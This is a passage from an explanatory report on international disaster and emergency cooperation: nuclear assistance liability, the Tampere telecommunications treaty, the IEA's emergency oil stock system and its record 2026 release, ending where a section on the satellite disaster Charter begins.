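An exclusion for gross negligence also requires someone to decide how careless the driver was. Under Article 13, a party may take an unresolved dispute about the convention to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but more than 30 states have rejected one or both of these procedures, so the two governments might have to keep negotiating.

The states involved could avoid much of this by agreeing on liability in the Assistance Action Plan. The IAEA's specimen plan instead refers all claims back to Article 10, which is of little use if the requesting state has rejected the relevant paragraph. The manual requires assisting states to insure their responders and equipment or accept the financial liability themselves. The IAEA accepts no liability for the responders or the equipment. An insured team can deploy before anyone settles who will finally pay, but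 its own government has then bought cover for a risk that Article 10 was meant to remove.

It is hard to know whether the opt-outs have ever kept a team at home, because governments rarely explain why they did not offer help.

### Bringing in emergency telecommunications

Customs officers and radio regulators can hold up foreign help even when nobody disputes the need for it. A relief agency may arrive with satellite telephones but no permit to import them or no licence for the frequencies they use. The *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation* (1998) deals with this problem.

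*How to become a party or be bound by the Tampere Convention* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, lists three barriers that the treaty waives: frequency licensing, restrictions on importing equipment, and limits on the movement of humanitarian teams. The treaty itself is more qualified, since Article 5 requires a requesting state to license the equipment quickly or exempt it from licensing, in accordance with its domestic laws. If a state ratifies without changing those laws, its customs officers may still have to follow the old ones.

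The request procedure closely resembles the one for nuclear emergencies, with the UN Emergency Relief Coordinator in the IAEA's place. The treaty is stricter about costs than the Assistance Convention. A state that wants payment must state the amount, or how it will be calculated, in writing before it provides the help. Either side can end the assistance by written notice without consulting the other first, but the two must then consult on how to conclude it and consider the risk to human life.

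The Assistance Convention sets a firm rule on immunity that states may reject, while the Tampere Convention requires a state to grant immunity only "to the extent permitted by its national law". None of the declarations made under the Tampere Convention concerns immunity, presumably because national law already gives governments the flexibility they want. The Assistance Convention's public list of opt-outs is more useful to a government about to send a team, because under the Tampere Convention that government would have to study the law of the country it wants to help.

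The Tampere Convention also covers organisations outside government, including companies. States may request telecommunications help from them directly, and their staff can receive immunity. ITU's *The Tampere Convention* describes the treaty as the first of its kind to give such personnel privileges and immunities. The Assistance Convention gives private staff these protections only when they act on behalf of the assisting party.

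Ratification has been slow. Delegates from 75 countries adopted the treaty unanimously, according to ITU's *A Life-Saving Treaty*, but it took effect only in January 2005, with 30 parties. The treaty's record in the Dutch database Overheid.nl, *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication resources for Disaster Mitigation*, listed 50 parties in August 2026. Saudi Arabia was the latest to join, in June 2025. Another 31 states have signed but not ratified, including Germany, Italy, Russia and the United States.

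The missing ratifications matter most in the countries that receive help, because the equipment has to cross their borders. Haiti and Nepal both signed in 1999, but neither had ratified when earthquakes devastated them in 2010 and 2015, and neither has since. Even a country that has ratified must have declared an emergency and accepted UN assistance before the treaty stops it from impeding relief agencies' communications, according to Logistics Cluster's *Information and Communication Technology (ICT)*, a guide for humanitarian workers. There appears to be no public count of how often anyone has invoked the treaty, so its effect on border delays remains unknown.

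## How the International Energy Agency's emergency oil system works

The treaties on nuclear assistance and relief telecommunications leave every government free to refuse a request for help. The oil-importing countries that founded the IEA wanted a firmer commitment because they had faced the 1973 oil crisis without one. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, had cut production and imposed an embargo, and the price of a barrel had risen from about $3 to about $12. According to *The International Energy Agency* (Paterson and Fleming, 2021), the importing countries struggled to match the exporters' unity and had little useful information about the market.

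By November 1974 the importers had signed a treaty to share out a shortage by formula, and the sharing would start without a new political decision. But all six of the agency's emergency actions since then have been collective actions, which members agree on case by case.

### Ninety days of imports

The treaty's current text, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022), requires each member to hold enough reserves to maintain normal consumption without net imports for a set period, originally 60 days and now 90. Net imports are imports minus exports, averaged over the previous calendar year, so a country that imports a net one million barrels a day must hold 90 million barrels. Canada, Mexico and Norway export more oil than they import and have no such duty.

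Under an annex, oil in refinery tanks, storage terminals, barges and tankers in port counts towards the requirement, while oil in pipelines, filling stations, military stores and tankers at sea does not. Members then subtract 10 per cent, because nobody can pump out the last of the oil in a tank or refinery. The country in the example must therefore hold 100 million barrels. It may store some of them abroad if the host government has agreed not to obstruct their transfer in an emergency.

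Oil that companies hold for everyday business also counts towards the 90 days, but refineries need part of it to keep running, so the figure overstates how much a government could release. At the end of 2011 members had about 4.1 billion barrels, of which governments and special agencies held 1.5 billion purely for emergencies, according to the IEA (2012). On average, members have stayed above the minimum. The IEA's *Oil security* puts the all-time low at about 108 days of net imports, in 2000, and the 2007 level at 122 days.

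### The treaty's plan for sharing a shortage

Under the treaty, if members together lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to 7 per cent of their normal consumption, each must cut its consumption by 7 per cent. If the loss reaches 12 per cent, each must cut by 10 per cent. In both cases members also share out the remaining oil. Under a separate rule, a single country whose losses would reduce its consumption by more than 7 per cent absorbs the first 7 per cent itself, and the others make up the rest in proportion to their own consumption.

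Invented numbers can show how sharing works in a group shortage. Suppose members normally consume 40 million barrels a day and lose 10 per cent of their supply, which leaves 36 million. After the compulsory 7 per cent cut they may consume 37.2 million, so 1.2 million barrels a day must come out of reserves. Each member supplies part of this in proportion to its share of the group's total reserve commitment. A country that normally uses 2 million barrels a day may now use 1.86 million. If it has 6 per cent of the reserve commitment, it must draw 72,000 barrels a day from its own reserves, which leaves it entitled to 1.788 million from production and imports. If it is getting only 1.7 million from those sources, other members must supply the missing 88,000 barrels a day, at a price based on comparable commercial deals. If it is getting 1.85 million, it must give up 62,000.

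Three bodies take part in starting these measures. The Secretariat is the agency's permanent staff in Paris. Member governments sit on the Management Committee and the Governing Board, and the Board takes the main decisions. Article 19 sets the three bodies' deadlines.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat reports that a threshold has been or will be reached | Immediately after its finding | 0 |
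| Management Committee meets to check the data | 48 hours | 2 |
| Committee reports to the Governing Board | 48 hours | 4 |
| Board meets | 48 hours | 6 |
| Board may stop, limit or delay the measures by special majority | 48 hours | 8 |
| Members carry out the measures | 15 days from confirmation | 23 |

The emergency measures go ahead unless the Board votes to stop them. Under the 2022 text, 30 countries have three general votes each, and another 100 votes are allocated by oil consumption, with the United States holding 42 of them. To stop the measures for a group shortage, opponents need 60 per cent of all 190 votes and at least 68 of the 90 general votes, which requires at least 23 countries. Eight countries can therefore prevent the measures from being stopped. Stopping help for a single country takes 81 general votes, or 27 countries, so four countries can ensure that the help goes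 ahead. This rule gives strong protection to a country that exporters have singled out, because its partners may be tempted not to help it.

The system's weak point is that its deadlines don't start until the Secretariat makes a finding, and the Secretariat's staff answer to the governments that would bear the burden. If the Secretariat makes no finding, a member can take its case to the Board, but activation is then no longer the default and requires a majority vote.

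Sweden tried this route in May 1979, after the Iranian revolution had cut world supplies. Its shortfall exceeded 7 per cent, according to the IEA's history of its first twenty years, but the Board found too little support for activation and sent the matter back to the Secretariat for study. The Secretariat blamed special conditions, including a hard winter, lower Soviet deliveries and price controls. Several oil companies said they would consider helping, the conditions eased, and Sweden's problem passed. The history presents this as a successful outcome. The episode also shows that members were reluctant to use a binding formula even when a shortfall seemed large enough to trigger it.

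### Why members adopted a looser procedure

The 1979–81 crisis did great economic damage without coming near the group threshold. Oil prices doubled during 1979 and were in the $40 range by December 1980, after the Iran-Iraq war had begun. In March 1979, members had agreed to cut their demand by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5 per cent. But this was a political promise by the group as a whole, with no individual targets, so it was hard to hold any country to account.

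The Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* explains why a serious disruption may never reach the threshold. In a working market, a buyer who loses one supplier competes for oil from others, so the price rises everywhere, consumption falls, and extra supply appears. The loss spreads so widely that no single country may record a shortfall near 7 per cent, even though all of them pay higher prices. On this argument, no change to the percentage would entirely solve the problem, because the treaty measures missing barrels and much of the harm comes through price.

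The Board responded in December 1981 by adopting a list of possible measures for smaller disruptions and a duty to meet promptly when a disruption threatened serious damage. In July 1984 it set up the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures (CERM), a procedure centred on releasing stocks. The Secretariat had argued that a release adds oil at once, that traders can see and count it, and that members have paid for the oil before the crisis. By then governments also held far more oil than in 1974. In 1995 the Board agreed that in a disruption of any size it would normally consider these flexible measures first. The treaty's sharing system remains available as a last resort.

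Members gave up the automatic start in exchange for this looser procedure, under which nothing happens until governments agree. The treaty requires unanimity for decisions that impose new obligations, but a member can abstain without blocking the rest, and the Board can exempt a member from a decision. The procedure is so informal that, as Paterson and Fleming report, scholars disagree about whether members have ever formally used CERM or merely coordinated their releases alongside it.

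To begin a collective action, the Secretariat estimates the supply loss, the commercial stocks available and the extra oil that producers could bring to market quickly, and it takes advice from an industry board. The Executive Director then consults the Governing Board. In 2012 the agency said this consultation could be done in 24 hours if necessary, while the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* allows a couple of days.

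Officially, the agency aims to replace missing oil and leave prices to the market, so high prices alone are not a reason to act. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since traders often notice a shortage first as a price rise, and the ministers who met in December 1980 openly wanted to relieve pressure on prices.

### How governments release the oil

Members hold emergency oil in three ways, and many combine them.

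| Form | Who holds the oil | Members that use only this form | How it reaches the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government stocks | The state, usually at the expense of its central budget | Czech Republic, New Zealand, United States | The government sells or lends it, for example by tender |
| Agency stocks | A separate body acting for the government or the oil industry | Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Ireland and others | The agency sells or lends it once the government has given permission |
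| Company obligations | Importers, refiners or wholesalers that must keep a minimum stock | Australia, Sweden, United Kingdom and others | The government temporarily lowers the minimum, which frees the difference for use or sale |

Japan, South Korea and Poland combine government stocks with company obligations, while countries including France, Italy and Spain combine agency stocks with company obligations.

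Company stocks can reach customers quickly because they are already in the supply chain. But lowering the required minimum only allows a company to sell, and a firm that expects prices to rise may prefer to wait. Government and agency stocks are easier for traders to see and for officials to control, though they too depend on someone wanting to buy. The IEA's history describes how both kinds of stocks were used in 1991. The United States offered more than four million tonnes of crude, and buyers took about half. Germany's stockholding agency offered its members about 650,000 tonnes of refined products, with a similar result. Japan lowered its companies' stock obligation by four days of imports, which freed 1.4 million tonnes.

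The treaty lets members hold their emergency stocks as crude oil or as refined products such as petrol and diesel. Crude is cheaper to store and suits a country with many refineries, which can turn it into whatever product is short, but it is of little use if a storm has shut down those refineries. EU members must hold at least a third of their stocks as specific refined products.

### Japan's share in 2005

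The basic rule for sharing a collective action is simple:

contribution = total release × (the country's oil consumption ÷ all members' oil consumption)

In September 2005, after hurricanes had hit the American Gulf coast, members agreed to provide 2 million barrels a day for 30 days. Jus Cogens (2005), a law blog, gives Japan's share as 12.2 per cent, which works out to 244,000 barrels a day, or about 7.3 million over the month. The American share of 44.2 per cent came to about 26.5 million barrels, so the country hit by the storms was also the largest contributor. This makes sense because the oil goes onto a world market and not to a particular country.

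Governments apply the rule loosely. In the 1991 plan, Japan promised 350,000 barrels a day out of 2.5 million, or 14 per cent. Spain's 62,000 barrels a day came entirely from measures to reduce consumption, which leave more oil for others just as releasing stocks does. In 2011 all 28 members approved the action, but only eight of the larger ones supplied the oil. Small countries took part in the decision without having to organise a sale of a few thousand barrels.

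### The releases of 1991 to 2022

| Action | Cause | Date | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gulf War | Plan agreed 11 January 1991, activated 17 January, ended 6 March | 2.5 million barrels a day, about 2 million of it from stocks |
| Second | Hurricanes Katrina and Rita | From 2 September 2005 | 2 million barrels a day for 30 days, or 60 million in all |
| Third | Civil war in Libya | 23 June 2011 | 60 million barrels |
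| Fourth | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 1 March 2022 | 62.7 million barrels |
| Fifth | The same | April 2022 | About 120 million barrels |

A sixth and much larger action followed in March 2026.

In 1991 members had more than five months to prepare. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the UN embargo that followed took 4.3 million barrels a day off the market. A week after the invasion the Board decided not to release any oil, because other producers and existing stocks could make up the loss. Over the autumn it had each government make its own decisions in advance. On 11 January it adopted a plan that set each country's contribution and authorised the Executive Director to activate it if fighting broke out. She did so on the day the air campaign began, after a long round of telephone consultations, and members had 15 days to deliver.

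Activation took only hours because governments had already settled the amounts. It also helped that they knew roughly when the emergency might come, since the Security Council had given Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait. France, Finland and Iceland were not IEA members but joined the plan with amounts of their own.

Oil companies had to share confidential data with the agency during the crisis, which could have exposed them to liability under competition law. Europe had granted an exemption in 1983. American companies needed a letter of approval from their government, and the agency got it eight days after asking. The American law behind that approval was due to expire at the end of September 1990, in the middle of the crisis, but the United States renewed it in time.

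IEA members acted within days of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but about four months after the fighting began in Libya. The IEA describes the release over Libya as a bridge until OPEC could raise its output in the third quarter. About 38 million of the 60 million barrels came from public stocks, and members made the rest available by lowering the amount of oil that companies had to hold. About two-thirds of the total was crude.

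Five days after the invasion of Ukraine began, members unanimously agreed to release 60 million barrels, in the first of two actions in 2022. Their individual offers came to slightly more. According to the IEA, over two-thirds came from public stocks, mostly as crude, while the company stocks were mainly refined products. The Irish Examiner's *IEA agrees to release emergency oil reserves* gives a total of 182.7 million barrels for the two actions, which leaves about 120 million for the second.

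The size of a loss does not reliably predict whether members will act. They acted collectively in 2005 and 2011, when losses were about 1.5 million and 1.6 million barrels a day. They did not do so when a strike in Venezuela removed up to 2.6 million barrels a day in 2002–03, or when the invasion of Iraq removed up to 2.3 million in 2003. The agency also considers how long a disruption is likely to last and how much spare oil producers can supply. These factors are sensible to consider, but they make the system much harder to predict than one with a fixed threshold.

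### Effects on prices

The effect of a release on prices is hard to isolate, and the agency's own assessments are mostly qualitative. After the Gulf War, its expert group on emergencies concluded that the Allies' early military advantage had a "decisive effect on markets" and that the release plan had a significant calming effect, which the group did not quantify. The two events happened within hours of each other, so simply comparing prices before and after 17 January cannot separate their effects.

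Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official, argued that the amount of oil offered in 1991 mattered more than the amount buyers took. If he was right, counting delivered barrels would underestimate the release's effect. But his claim is hard to disprove, because an unnecessary release can look the same afterwards as one that prevented a panic. The IEA judged the Libyan action successful because it eased a tight market, but gave no estimate of what prices would have been without it.

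Such an estimate depends heavily on how strongly supply and demand respond to price. Suppose a release adds 2 per cent to world supply for a month, roughly what members promised in 2005. If a 10 per cent fall in price cuts supply and raises demand by a combined 1 per cent, the price must fall by about 20 per cent before the market absorbs the extra oil. If the response is twice as strong, a fall of 10 per cent is enough. Both responses are assumptions chosen for illustration.

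The real effect is probably smaller than this calculation implies, because buyers can store some of the extra oil and some companies might have sold from their own stocks anyway. The IEA's history quotes two researchers, Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, who thought companies would probably have done so in late 1980 even if governments had not urged them to use up their stocks. Storage was expensive and business was slack, so companies already had good reasons to sell. The researchers still believed that governments had helped end the crisis by avoiding competitive bidding and showing that they were ready to use their reserves.

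### How members check each other's readiness

The agency publishes each member's stocks every month, in days of net imports, so outsiders can see who falls short. It also reviews each member's emergency arrangements about every five years. Staff from the Secretariat and officials from other member countries examine the procedures, all members discuss the resulting report, and the agency publishes the main recommendations. In RANET, by contrast, a state offering help is reviewed only if it invites a review.

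The agency holds exercises every two years to test how quickly governments can sell their emergency oil, since stock figures show only that the oil exists. One part takes place entirely by email and checks whether officials in the capitals can supply emergency data. In the other, delegates meet in Paris with industry experts and guests from non-member countries to work through an invented disruption.

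The agency ran seven earlier exercises between 1976 and 1992 to prepare members for the treaty's sharing system. Oil companies and governments matched surplus oil to shortages on paper, and some exercises lasted more than two months. In 1980 the agency also set up an arbitration centre, with a panel of arbitrators chosen in advance, for disputes between buyers and sellers of shared oil. By 1995 the centre had not heard a case. The exercises trained staff and improved the flow of data, which members used in the Gulf crisis, but much of the effort went into a procedure they have preferred to avoid.

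### China, India and the membership rule

Only members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies, may join the treaty. China and India are among the largest oil importers but are not OECD members. They therefore have no duty to the IEA to hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of imports, no vote on a release and no obligation to contribute to one. Changing the membership rule would require a unanimous amendment.

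Non-members still benefit from a release, because extra oil lowers the price for every buyer. Zee Business' *IEA nations to counter West Asia crisis with mega oil release* reported that India publicly welcomed the 2026 action. But a large non-member importer can undo part of the effect by buying oil for its own reserve during the release. If members release 2 million barrels a day and one non-member stores 500,000 of them, a quarter of the extra oil never reaches consumers.

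The agency consults large oil consumers outside its membership. During a major disruption, it asks them whether they can release oil of their own, or at least refrain from stockpiling while members release theirs. China and India are association countries, which cooperate with the IEA but do not have the rights and duties of members. The IEA has set up emergency hotlines with these countries, and it held joint exercises with India in 2012 and with China in 2015. None of this obliges either country to act, but the example of France, Finland and Iceland in 1991 shows that a country can take on a specific share of a release without first joining the treaty.

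## What the 2026 oil release promised and delivered

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, Iranian attacks and the withdrawal of marine insurance had almost stopped tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In 2025, an average of 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. Gulf producers ran short of storage for oil they could not ship, and by 12 March they had cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day. The IEA's March *Oil Market Report* (2026) called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market.

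### Eleven days to a decision

Energy ministers of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met at the IEA's Paris headquarters shortly before IEA members decided to act. *Statement by IEA Executive Director Fatih Birol* reports that the ministers discussed all the available options, including emergency stocks. Birol called an extraordinary meeting of all member governments for 10 March, and the next day the 32 members agreed unanimously to make 400 million barrels available, more than double the total for the two releases of 2022. Even so, traders were unsure whether reserves alone could offset a long disruption, according to Xu (2026) in *IEA launches record strategic oil release as Middle East war disrupts supply*.

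Members again chose a collective action over the treaty's formula for sharing a shortage, so each government kept control of its own contribution. The IEA (2026) announced that each country would release oil over a period that suited its national circumstances. The announcement gave no daily rate, end date or split between crude oil and refined products. This flexibility probably helped 32 governments agree in a day, but it meant nobody could tell in March how much oil would arrive in any particular month.

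Members had submitted their plans by 15 March. The IEA (2026) reported that Asian and Pacific members would make oil available immediately, and members in Europe and the Americas would do so from the end of the month. This order suited the emergency because more than 90 per cent of the crude that normally left through the strait went to buyers east of Suez.

### What the pledges contained

A later country table from the IEA (2026) puts the pledges at 426 million barrels, somewhat more than the headline figure.

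| Country | Pledge (million barrels) | Form, where known |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | Government crude |
| Japan | 79.8 | 54.0 government crude, 25.8 refined products from company stocks |
| Canada | 23.6 | Extra production |
| South Korea | 22.5 | No details at the time |
| Germany | 19.5 | Public stocks |
| France | 14.6 | No details at the time |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 | Company stocks, mostly refined products |
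| 23 other members | 80.0 | Mixed |

About 28 million barrels of the total were increased production promised by Canada and Mexico, which have no duty to hold reserves. New production helps buyers as much as oil released from stocks, but high prices would have encouraged Canadian companies to pump more anyway, so it is hard to know how much of this oil the pledges added. Excluding this production, the pledges come to 399 million barrels, almost exactly the amount members had announced.

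Another 119 million barrels were company stocks, which firms could sell or keep. The remaining 280 million came from public stocks, and the United States supplied more than 60 per cent of those.

The United States also lent oil from its reserve rather than selling it, and companies that borrow it must later return a larger quantity. Libnanews' *Pétrole : la réserve stratégique américaine au plus bas depuis 1982* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy has secured commitments to return more than 216 million barrels, 44 million of them in effect interest, starting in early 2027. The loans let the government refill its reserve without buying oil, but companies will have to take oil off the market to repay them.

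About 70 per cent of the pledged oil was crude, including the whole American share, while European members mainly offered refined products. This difference attracted little attention in March, when crude itself was scarce, but by autumn it had become the main source of conflict between members.

### How much oil arrived, and when

The averages below allow the volume released to be compared with the flow the war interrupted. They start on 11 March. Those for November run to the day the IEA published its report, so they may slightly understate the rate.

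| Date | Total released (million barrels) | Average per day (million barrels) | Share of the 20 million that had passed through Hormuz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | 300 | 2.1 | 11% |
| 7 October | 325 | 1.5 | 8% |
| 13 November | 349 | 1.4 | 7% |
| End of February 2027 (scheduled) | About 420 | 1.2 | 6% |

The 400 million barrels equal 20 days of the strait's normal traffic. Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026) gives about 26 days because it counts only crude.

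The comparison with Hormuz somewhat understates the release's contribution, because not all of the 20 million barrels a day disappeared from the market. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could send part of their crude by pipeline to ports outside the strait, and producers elsewhere raised output. World supply between March and September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), which summarises the IEA's November report. Emergency oil covered roughly a fifth of that loss.

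Deliveries were concentrated in the first months. Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* (2026) reports that members had released about 164 million barrels by the time of the IEA's May report. Government stocks supplied 2.5 million barrels a day in May, 1.5 million in June and 750,000 in July. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA: Emergency reserve withdrawals slow* attributes much of the slowdown to Japan and South Korea, which had found more crude elsewhere. Asian and Pacific members released 44 million barrels in May and only 4 million in July. American withdrawals also halved between June and July.

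Between the end of July and 7 October, members released only about 25 million barrels, or 370,000 a day. The slowdown was reasonable for a country whose refineries had enough crude again. But it was awkward for the group, because refined products were becoming scarcer and most of the oil that members had promised but not yet released was crude.

### The dispute over diesel

Diesel powers lorries, tractors and many ships, so users cannot easily cut back when supplies run short. Its supply depends on refineries as well as crude, and the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. Russia had also restricted diesel exports. Europe imports more diesel than it exports and had turned to American suppliers to replace lost Gulf cargoes. By late September, diesel prices were at record levels in many countries, including the United States, which was due to hold midterm elections on 3 November.

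The American government argued that Europeans were holding large emergency stocks of diesel while buying American fuel, and warned that it might ban diesel exports unless they released more. According to BOL News' *G7 moves to boost fuel supplies after Trump pressure*, American refineries have about 1.2 to 1.5 million barrels a day of diesel and similar fuels left for export. Keeping that fuel at home could have lowered prices for American drivers for a while, but it would have badly hurt Europe. President Trump later said a ban was "never really on the table".

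At a video conference on 2 October chaired by President Macron of France, G7 leaders announced a coordinated release of 100 million barrels over four months through the IEA, with a substantial amount of diesel in the first 20 days. They also promised not to restrict energy exports to each other and agreed to stagger refinery maintenance. They did not specify in their statement how much of the total would be diesel or which countries would supply it. Cyprus Mail's *G7 countries agree on release of diesel and oil stocks* (2026) reports that European governments had discussed a more specific French proposal that day, under which Europe would release 50 million barrels of diesel and IEA members 50 million of crude. The diesel would have been about 17 per cent of the EU's emergency stocks of diesel and similar fuel, or roughly 3 per cent of its annual consumption.

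Analysts doubted that the 100 million barrels were new. The leaders had written that they would implement "our commitments", taking into account those already fulfilled, which suggested that they meant the commitments made in March. JPMorgan concluded that the figure "does not represent 100 million barrels of new intervention", according to Geo News (2026), and Germany's economy ministry mentioned only releasing the volume already set in March. Analysts at Energy Aspects, a consultancy, called the agreement a political statement with a large number meant to dissuade Trump from banning exports.

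IEA members pledged 426 million barrels in March 2026 and had released about 325 million by early October, leaving about 101 million. This matches the IEA's statement on 7 October that about 100 million barrels of the March pledges had yet to reach the market. Its members agreed that day to complete the release as soon as possible and to put diesel first "to the extent possible", as Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026) reported. Some countries had by then released more than they had pledged, so the combined shortfall of the others must have been larger than the overall shortfall.

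Birol wrote to governments before a Governing Board meeting on 15 October, asking them to consider releasing more diesel even if they had met their pledges. Hürriyet Daily News reports that he asked for possible volumes and dates. He could not set these himself because the March agreement had left both to each government.

Eleven European countries, including Belgium, promised 20.5 million barrels of diesel in late October. Belgium's energy minister had maintained that the reserves existed to guarantee supply, not to regulate prices, but on 3 November the government agreed to release 35,000 tonnes of diesel, or about 260,000 barrels. The IEA's table had listed a Belgian contribution of 0.3 million barrels in March, so the government appears to have taken almost eight months to settle the details of its original pledge.

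Oil Review's *Бельгія вирішила вивільнити 35 тис. тонн дизельного пального зі стратегічних резервів* (2026) contrasts the Belgian approach with the French one. Belgian law requires the government to sell at the market price. France sold diesel to distributors at a discount, and the supermarket chain E.Leclerc cut its price by 21 cents a litre at 742 filling stations. French drivers got visible relief, but a lower price also encourages them to use more of a scarce fuel. The two countries therefore had different aims within the same collective action, since Belgium was adding supply while France was also subsidising consumers.

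### Prices before and after

Brent crude, the main international benchmark, traded at around $70 a barrel before the war and came close to $120 in early March. By 10 March, the day before the decision, it had fallen to about $88. Traders may already have expected a release by then, but the price moved by almost $35 in a single day that week, so we cannot attribute the fall to any one cause.

The price was above $100 again by the following Monday. That day Birol called the release a "buffer for now" and said it had helped restrain the increase, according to 2 News' *Oil Prices*. He may have been right, but he did not estimate how much further the price might have risen without the release.

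Up to 7 October, the release averaged about 1.5 per cent of world oil consumption. Under the same illustrative assumptions used for the 2005 release, the price would have been roughly 8 to 15 per cent higher without it, though the real effect was probably smaller.

The G7 agreement of 2 October is a narrower test because it contained so little new oil. European diesel futures fell by nearly 6 per cent after news of the talks, and American diesel futures by about 3 per cent. Brent briefly dropped below $100, then recovered to about $102 as fighting continued in the region. Diesel futures may have fallen as much because traders saw less risk of an American export ban as because they expected extra fuel. In Britain, diesel passed £2 a litre for the first time on the same day.

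Brent still cost about $96 a barrel in mid-November, after supply had overtaken demand. The release had not restored pre-war prices, though that was never its official purpose.

### How far the reserves fell

In March, the governments of IEA members held about 1.25 billion barrels for emergencies, and companies held another 600 million under government obligation. In October the IEA put the government total at around 1.1 billion, including more than 200 million barrels of diesel, but the true figure may be lower. IFRF's *IEA June 2026 Oil market report* (2026) reports that government stocks in OECD countries had fallen by 163 million barrels by the end of May, to their lowest level since 1990. At the rates published for June and July, governments would have drawn nearly 70 million more by August, leaving closer to one billion. The difference between this estimate and the IEA's total could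 come from rounding or from which stocks the agency counted.

The United States accounted for the largest part of the decline. Its Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which can hold 714 million barrels, fell by about 145 million, from 415.4 million on 20 March to 270.5 million on 27 November. The reserve was last that low in August 1982, when the government was still filling it. It will hold roughly 243 million barrels once the United States releases the rest of the oil it pledged.

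If borrowers return all 216 million barrels on time, the reserve will end up larger than it was before the war. Until then, the country has much less oil to offer in another emergency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has warned that the reserve is ageing and has no target size, Occhino (2026) reports in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*. According to UA.News' *IEA accelerated oil reserve release due to tight diesel market* (2026), the auditors found no long-term plan for it after 2016, even though nearly 70 per cent of the oil released since 1985 had left between 2014 and 2025.

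The March announcement set no date for refilling anyone's stocks. In October, G7 leaders asked the IEA for a report within 20 days that would include advice on replenishment, according to The Brussels Times' *G7 accelerates oil release as market crisis sparks diesel shortages*. Refilling too early pushes prices up again, but governments remain exposed until they refill. The IEA expects supply to exceed demand by about 3.8 million barrels a day in 2027. If that forecast holds, the market could fairly easily absorb the American repayments of 216 million barrels, which come to about 600,000 a day if spread over a year.

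### Relief or postponement

By November the worst of the crude shortage seemed to be over. Gulf producers had found ways around the disruption, including sending tankers through the strait with their tracking signals switched off. Gulf oil exports reached 18.4 million barrels a day in October, still 26 per cent below their pre-war level, according to Trend's *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027* (2026). World oil stocks rose that month for the first time since June.

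Members nevertheless planned to keep releasing oil, because refineries were not yet producing enough diesel. Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) puts the volume still to be released by the end of February 2027 at 71 million barrels, including 15 million of diesel. Nearly all the diesel will come from French and German government stocks. Kpler, a data company, had expected that political interest would fade after the American elections and that some barrels would never arrive. The American reserve continued to fall every week in November, which counts against that prediction for crude, but the largest diesel deliveries are not due until January.

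Members will have released about 420 million barrels if they keep to the schedule. *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* (2026), an analysis in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan of who will refill the reserves, treats this as exceeding the March ceiling. The total is above the 400 million barrels that members announced and the 399 million they pledged from stocks, but slightly below the 426 million in the country table, which includes extra production.

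Those who think the system worked can point to how quickly members made the decision and when the oil arrived. Members delivered about 270 million barrels by the end of June, when the shortage was severe, and they still held large stocks when Gulf exports recovered. No government blocked the action, and the October dispute ended with more diesel on its way to market and no export ban. Members had used the mechanism only five times in half a century, yet it handled a release larger than all the earlier ones since 2005 combined.

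The less favourable reading is that consumers did more than governments to balance the market. World demand in the second quarter was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, while emergency oil supplied about 2.5 million. Airlines had cancelled flights, factories lacked raw materials, and high prices forced people to use less. The shortage of crude then eased because Gulf exports resumed, which the IEA could not bring about. The agency had called the release a "stop-gap measure" in March and kept insisting that only regular shipping through the strait would solve the problem.

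Both accounts fit the record, because an emergency stock can only cover a shortfall temporarily, and its value depends on what happens during that time. If drawn at the May 2026 rate, the 1.1 billion barrels that governments reported in October would last about 14 months. If they had to replace all the output that Gulf producers had shut in in May, more than 14 million barrels a day, they would last less than 80 days.

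## How space agencies share satellite images after disasters

Satellite images lose their value quickly, although they do not run out as emergency oil does. A flood map helps a rescue team only while the water is still there. The Charter's members, which include American, Chinese, European and Russian agencies, try to get such maps to disaster authorities in time. Several of these agencies take turns running the Charter's emergency desk.

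### An agreement among agencies

The idea came from UNISPACE III, a United Nations space conference in Vienna in July 1999. Many agencies already had satellites observing the Earth, but nobody coordinated them for disaster relief. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French agency CNES started the Charter, and the Canadian Space Agency signed it on 20 October 2000. The Charter became operational on 1 November, according to *Charter Members and Partners* on its website. Later that month a huge landslide struck Slovenia, whose civil protection service asked for images on 27 November. In this first activation, Airbus supplied an archive image taken in August and a new one taken two days after the request, according to the company's *Getting life-saving satellite imagery to where it's needed most* (2020).

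The Charter's signatories are agencies and satellite operators rather than states. Under the *Text of the Charter* (2000), they cooperate voluntarily, with "no funds being exchanged between them", and promise only their "best endeavours". The Korea Times' *Korea space agency joins int'l satellite alliance for global disaster relief* (2026) describes the arrangement as non-binding. A member can leave with 180 days' notice. To join, an applicant must bring a significant contribution, pay its share of the common costs and win every existing member's approval.

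Such loose terms give a country no claim against an agency that fails to take a picture, but they also let the founders move quickly. The Charter was first activated sixteen months after it was proposed at a conference, while the Tampere Convention on emergency telecommunications took more than six years to get enough ratifications to take effect.

Members promise only their best endeavours, but according to the Charter's *Guidelines and information for entities applying for Charter Membership* (2016), they put its requests ahead of everything except the health and safety of their own spacecraft. They do not have to buy extra capacity for these requests, so a request may displace an image that the agency had planned to take for someone else.

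### Which disasters qualify

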